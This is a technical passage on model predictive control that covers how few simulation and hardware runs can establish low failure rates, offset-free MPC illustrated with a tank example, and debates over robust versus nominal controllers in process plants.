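If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, one can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

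| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A few dozen runs are enough to expose common failures. If a controller fails 35% of the time, as nominal MPC does on the second plant of McAllister and Rawlings, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs is about two in a million. But 30 runs without a failure cannot distinguish a safe controller from one that fails in one run out of ten. The proof, not the simulation, rules out violations for their tightened controller.

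Liu and colleagues reported 1,000 safe runs for each of their two vehicles. Those results are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, three times the rate their design permits. They would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to confirm a rate below 0.01% by simulation alone.

A long series without failures can also show that a controller is too cautious. *Combining Gaussian processes and polynomial chaos expansions* (2021) reports no violations in 400 runs of a stochastic controller that was allowed to violate its constraints 5% of the time. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 0.75%. The controller took 2.9 seconds per optimisation, 63 times as long as nominal MPC, which had large violations.

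More runs cannot show the effect of disturbances that the simulator never generates. In the mass-and-spring test, the disturbance force never exceeds 0.2, so no number of runs would show what happens at 0.3.

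## Laboratory experiments and industrial plants

Real machines have wheel slip, sensor delays, worn parts and other effects that a simulator may leave out, so a hardware test can expose wrong assumptions in the simulation. But hardware runs are slow and costly, and most experiments include too few of them to measure a low failure rate.

### Nominal and robust control of the same robot

*Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (Gao, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a nominal and a robust controller on the same wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a path through two narrow corridors, one L-shaped and one S-shaped, at slow, medium and fast settings. Both controllers represent obstacles as many points and the robot as a polygon with rounded padding. The robust controller also surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid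 of possible errors and is designed to keep the robot clear of the obstacles for every error in the ellipsoid.

The robust controller had fewer and milder violations, which are overlaps between the robot's padded outline and an obstacle point. Each controller drove the robot for just over four minutes. At 20 plans per second, this gives about 4,800 distance measurements, but successive measurements come from the same pass through a corridor, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.

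The robust controller still had some violations because it departs from the tube theorems in several ways:

- It calculates the ellipsoids from a linearised model, so they may miss part of the real error.
- It searches for the obstacle points nearest to the planned position, and may overlook a point that matters only after a disturbance.
- It stops the optimiser early. In tests on a laptop, the main part of the optimisation took a median of 107 milliseconds for the robust problem and 58 for the nominal one, but the robot needs a new plan every 50.
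- It treats the collision constraints as soft.

Gao and colleagues based the assumed disturbances on data. They took the uncertainty in position from the robot's localisation software and the model error from fitting the model to measurements. These figures are covariances, which describe typical errors. The designer can scale them up for extra safety, but a tube theorem requires a bound on the largest error.

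### Other machines

Mestres and colleagues also compared two filters directly on hardware, in an experiment on a sloping ramp. The filter based on recorded data clearly did better than the one that assumed zero disturbance. But it succeeded in four of five runs, which is compatible with any true success rate between 28% and 99.5% at 95% confidence, so five runs are too few to confirm a stated probability of safety.

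Other experiments compare advanced controllers with each other. *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) tested its controller on a custom-built quadcopter, where it had lower tracking errors on all three axes of rotation than the other controllers and used less control effort. In an earlier hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real control hardware to a simulated vehicle, its errors were 2% to 18% lower than those of two other controllers, depending on the axis and the controller. Neither of those two was a nominal MPC, so the test does not show how the robust design compares with one that ignores disturbances. The quadcopter also needed different controller settings for each axis because of differences in its hardware.

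In *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation*, Badakis, Lazar and Tóth (2026) flew a palm-sized Crazyflie quadcopter with a controller that adds a learned Gaussian-process correction to a simple physical model. The method assumes that the remaining noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and it approximates each predicted state by a Gaussian distribution. Badakis and colleagues note that many controllers of this type skip propagating the variance through the prediction because the calculation takes too long. Such a controller may still predict the average motion well, but it lacks a proper basis for its safety margins.

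An experiment is more informative if it provokes the failure that the controller should prevent. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), the experimenters moved a robot arm's target to draw the arm towards obstacles. The arm respected all its constraints. The experiment checked the state limits and the distance to obstacles at every sampling instant. A third check tested whether a later predicted state lay in a safe set from which the arm could continue without violating its constraints. This check used the output of a neural network, so it was only as reliable as the network.

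### Controllers in process plants

*Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control* (Rawlings and McAllister, 2023) describes an early industrial attempt at robust MPC. In 1988, a research team at Shell applied a min-max controller to the company's standard benchmark problem and found it no more robust than nominal MPC. A few years later, Mayne traced the result to the fact that the controller used a fixed list of inputs instead of a feedback policy.

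According to Mayne, process plants usually use soft state constraints and omit the terminal constraint to avoid infeasibility. Mayne describes the robust and stochastic alternatives to a nominal model as impractical for most process-control problems, but does not estimate what share of plants use a nominal model.

*Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) tested controllers for a robot arm with an inexact model, and nominal MPC became infeasible in every run. The paper's design, which uses a tube of variable size, handled more than three times as much uncertainty as a design with a rigid tube. The arm took longer to reach its goal when uncertainty was greater.

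Inherent robustness is a plausible explanation for the success of nominal MPC in industry, but the theorem of Allan and colleagues applies to controllers with a terminal constraint, which most plants leave out. Mayne partly addresses this gap by noting that, from a suitable set of starting states, the optimal plan ends in the terminal set even without the constraint. A plant in one of these states has the benefit of a terminal constraint without the risk of infeasibility.

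Model quality has the largest influence on performance in industrial installations, according to two surveys cited by Kuntz and Rawlings (Qin and Badgwell, 2003; Darby and Nikolaou, 2012). A model that was accurate when the controller was installed can become inaccurate as equipment wears or operating conditions change.

### Margins set by trial

Engineers who use soft constraints can still tighten the limits to make violations rarer. If they have no bound on the disturbance from which to calculate how much to tighten them, they can choose the amount by trial.

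Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, turn this trial into a statistical test. They propose several candidate controllers with different margins, run each under the same randomly drawn conditions, and record measures such as the worst constraint violation. If there are M candidates and K measures, it is enough to have

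n ≥ (1/ε) ln(MK/δ)

test runs. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new run is worse than the worst test run is then at most ε, for every candidate and each measure separately. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, one controller with one measure needs 691 runs. Ten controllers with two measures need 991, so comparing many settings adds little to the number of runs per controller.

The method needs no bound on the disturbance or the model error, but the test conditions must have the same distribution as the operating conditions. Gracia and colleagues tested their controller on a real Siemens industrial computer, but the chemical reactor it controlled was simulated.

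A margin can also be too wide. If the operator's target lies between the stricter limit and the real one, the controller settles short of the target.

### Removing a steady offset

A wrong model often makes the plant settle away from its setpoint. For example, an unmodelled inflow of 0.3 holds the tank's level at 0.485. Offset-free MPC removes this offset. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) describes two common approaches. One adds integral action, which keeps adjusting the input as long as an error remains. The other adds a fictitious disturbance to the model and estimates it from the measurements.

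For the tank, the second approach uses the model x+ = x + u + d, with d constant. Write d̂ for the current estimate of d. The controller repeats these steps:

1. Predict the next level as x + u + d̂, and compare this prediction with the measured level.
2. Add a fraction L of the prediction error to d̂.
3. Find the input that would hold the corrected model at the target. For the tank, this is −d̂.
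4. Run MPC with a cost that penalises deviations from the target and from this holding input. Away from the limits, the result is u = −d̂ − 0.618x.

The table shows a tank that starts at its target with an unmodelled inflow of 0.3 and L = 0.5.

| Step | Level without the estimate | Level with the estimate | Estimate d̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.265 | 0.225 |
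| 3 | 0.458 | 0.176 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.105 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 0.059 | 0.291 |
| Many | 0.485 | 0 | 0.300 |

The estimate stops changing only when the prediction error is zero. At that point the corrected model predicts the plant's resting state exactly, even if it is wrong everywhere else. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) states the general requirement that the controller must not plan any further move when the plant rests at its target, so its predictions at rest must be unbiased.

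The estimate need not equal any physical disturbance. Suppose the pump is also 50% stronger than the model assumes. An input of −0.2 then balances the inflow of 0.3, so the estimate settles at 0.2. The level still reaches its target because the estimate accounts for the combined effect of the inflow and the wrong pump gain. *Offset-free Nonlinear MPC with Koopman-based Surrogate Models* (2025) uses the same idea with a model learned from data. Without this correction, the model's errors would let the plant get only close to its target.

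A faster estimator removes the offset sooner but makes the loop more sensitive. The next table gives the largest error in pump gain at which the tank remains stable, ignoring the input limit. It also gives the variance of the level when the model is correct apart from purely random noise, so there is no offset to remove.

| Fraction L | Stable for gain errors θ below | Variance of the level compared with no estimator |
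|---|---|---|
| 0 (no estimator) | 2.24 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 102% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 124% |

With L = 1, the controller treats each random disturbance as if it would last and corrects for it again at the next step. A pump 60% stronger than assumed would make this loop unstable, but the original controller tolerates it easily.

### What theorists have proved about offset-free control

The argument that the offset vanishes applies only if the loop settles, which most proofs took for granted for more than twenty years. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, note that the standard results from 2002 and 2003 assume the closed loop is stable. A 2015 result proved stability for a nonlinear design, but only when the controller measures the whole state. Industry had therefore long used the method on nonlinear plants without a general stability proof.

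Kuntz and Rawlings give the first general proof for nonlinear plants. Their main conditions are:

- The stage and terminal costs are quadratic, apart from penalties for exceeding soft limits, and the equations of the plant and the model are differentiable.
- The estimator of the state and the disturbance is itself robustly stable.
- The steady-state target lies strictly inside the soft limits.
- The mismatch between plant and model is small enough.

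The plant then follows its target without offset once the target and the disturbances stop changing. If they keep changing, the offset stays within a bound that depends on the size of the changes. As in the theorems on inherent robustness, "small enough" is not quantified.

A tank whose target is exactly its soft upper limit of 1 shows why the condition on the limits is needed. If the level is a small distance e above the target, the stage cost includes a penalty proportional to e. The terminal cost is proportional to e², so for small e it cannot fall by as much as the stage cost, and the standard stability condition fails. Moving the target slightly below the limit solves the problem because the penalty is then zero near the target. The margins set by hand in industrial practice therefore also help with the stability proof.

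Estimating a disturbance does not correct the model. At rest, the tank with a pump 50% too strong and an inflow of 0.3 gives the same measurements as one with a correct pump and an inflow of 0.2. An engineer has to change the input to tell them apart. Raising u by 0.1 makes the level rise by 0.15 per step in the first tank and by 0.1 in the second. Fitting a new model therefore usually means disrupting production for a while, whereas estimating a disturbance requires only routine measurements.

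### Mayne's case against complexity

Mayne argued in 2015 that much research on robust and stochastic MPC did not meet the needs of the process industries, partly because of how controllers are maintained. A car maker can have experts design one controller for a large number of identical vehicles. Process plants differ from one another, and their operators, who are rarely control specialists, have to maintain the controller. They need to understand what it is doing, for example by looking at its predicted trajectories and the limits on them. A robust controller that optimises a fixed list of inputs may predict such a wide range of outcomes that displaying them is of little use.

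The other reason is computing time. Mayne describes a modest process-control problem as having 150 states, 50 inputs and at least 50 soft state constraints. At that size, even nominal MPC is limited to a horizon of about ten steps. A stochastic controller that imposes each constraint for a few thousand sampled disturbance sequences has to handle about 100,000 constraints. A large plant may have 283 inputs and more than 600 constrained outputs.

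Mayne also recalls a 1969 warning by the control theorist W. M. Wonham about including randomness in the design of feedback controllers. Wonham expected only marginal improvements from this unless the disturbances were very large, in which case the system would be "useless anyway". Mayne hopes this forecast is wrong, but concludes that researchers should compare stochastic controllers with conventional MPC.

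As an alternative, Mayne proposes to move most of the work offline:

1. Plan a nominal trajectory to the target under tightened limits, such as half the real range.
2. At each step, use a second nominal MPC, without state constraints, to steer the plant back towards that trajectory.
3. Before operation, search for tightened limits that keep the real plant within its true limits under the expected disturbances.

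The offline search can be hard, but it involves only a few parameters and has no deadline. If a stated probability of staying within the limits is acceptable, the designer can check the limits on sampled disturbances. The controller on the plant still solves only nominal problems.

### Replies from later designs

Several later designs follow this advice. Gracia and colleagues choose margins from test runs, then run a nominal controller with soft constraints, written in programming languages standard on industrial computers. Each solution takes up to a few seconds, which is fast enough for a slow chemical process but not for a robot. Köhler and Zeilinger's stochastic controller also needs about as much computing time as nominal MPC.

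Researchers have also reduced the computation needed to update margins during operation. The wheeled robot of Gao and colleagues uses the fast tube method that Messerer describes. The robot computed its 20 plans per second on an ordinary onboard computer, but this required dropping the formal guarantee.

These results weaken the objection about computing time for small systems. The examples are a robot and a single reactor, so the objection remains open for Mayne's typical plant with 150 states. The results also do not address maintenance. An operator who finds that the plant runs too far from its limits must know whether to adjust the assumed disturbance, the permitted risk or the model. A margin set by hand is easier to understand, but someone still has to notice when changes in the plant have made it too small.

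Mayne's theoretical complaint has also been partly addressed. In 2015, stochastic MPC had no fully satisfactory set of terminal conditions. McAllister and Rawlings have since given conditions that guarantee stability in expectation for nonlinear plants, but only for bounded disturbances.

### Unreported failures and separate protection

Thousands of industrial installations show that nominal MPC is useful, but not how often it fails. Installation counts don't show how many controllers operators have turned off, and companies have little reason to report it when they do so because of bad performance. Laboratory reports have a similar bias because researchers usually adjust a controller until it works before recording the runs they publish.

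A plant's accident record is also a poor measure of its controller, because plants with serious hazards normally have separate protection, such as relief valves and automatic shutdown systems, that operates independently of the MPC. Suppose the tank has an operating limit of 1, an independent switch that stops the inflow at 1.3, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under nominal MPC with a target level of 1, the level exceeds the operating limit in half of all steps and triggers the switch about once in 740 steps. Under a controller with a target of 0.8, it triggers the switch about once in 3.5 million steps. Neither tank spills as long as the switch works, so the difference between the two controllers appears only in the records of limit violations and shutdowns, which companies rarely publish.
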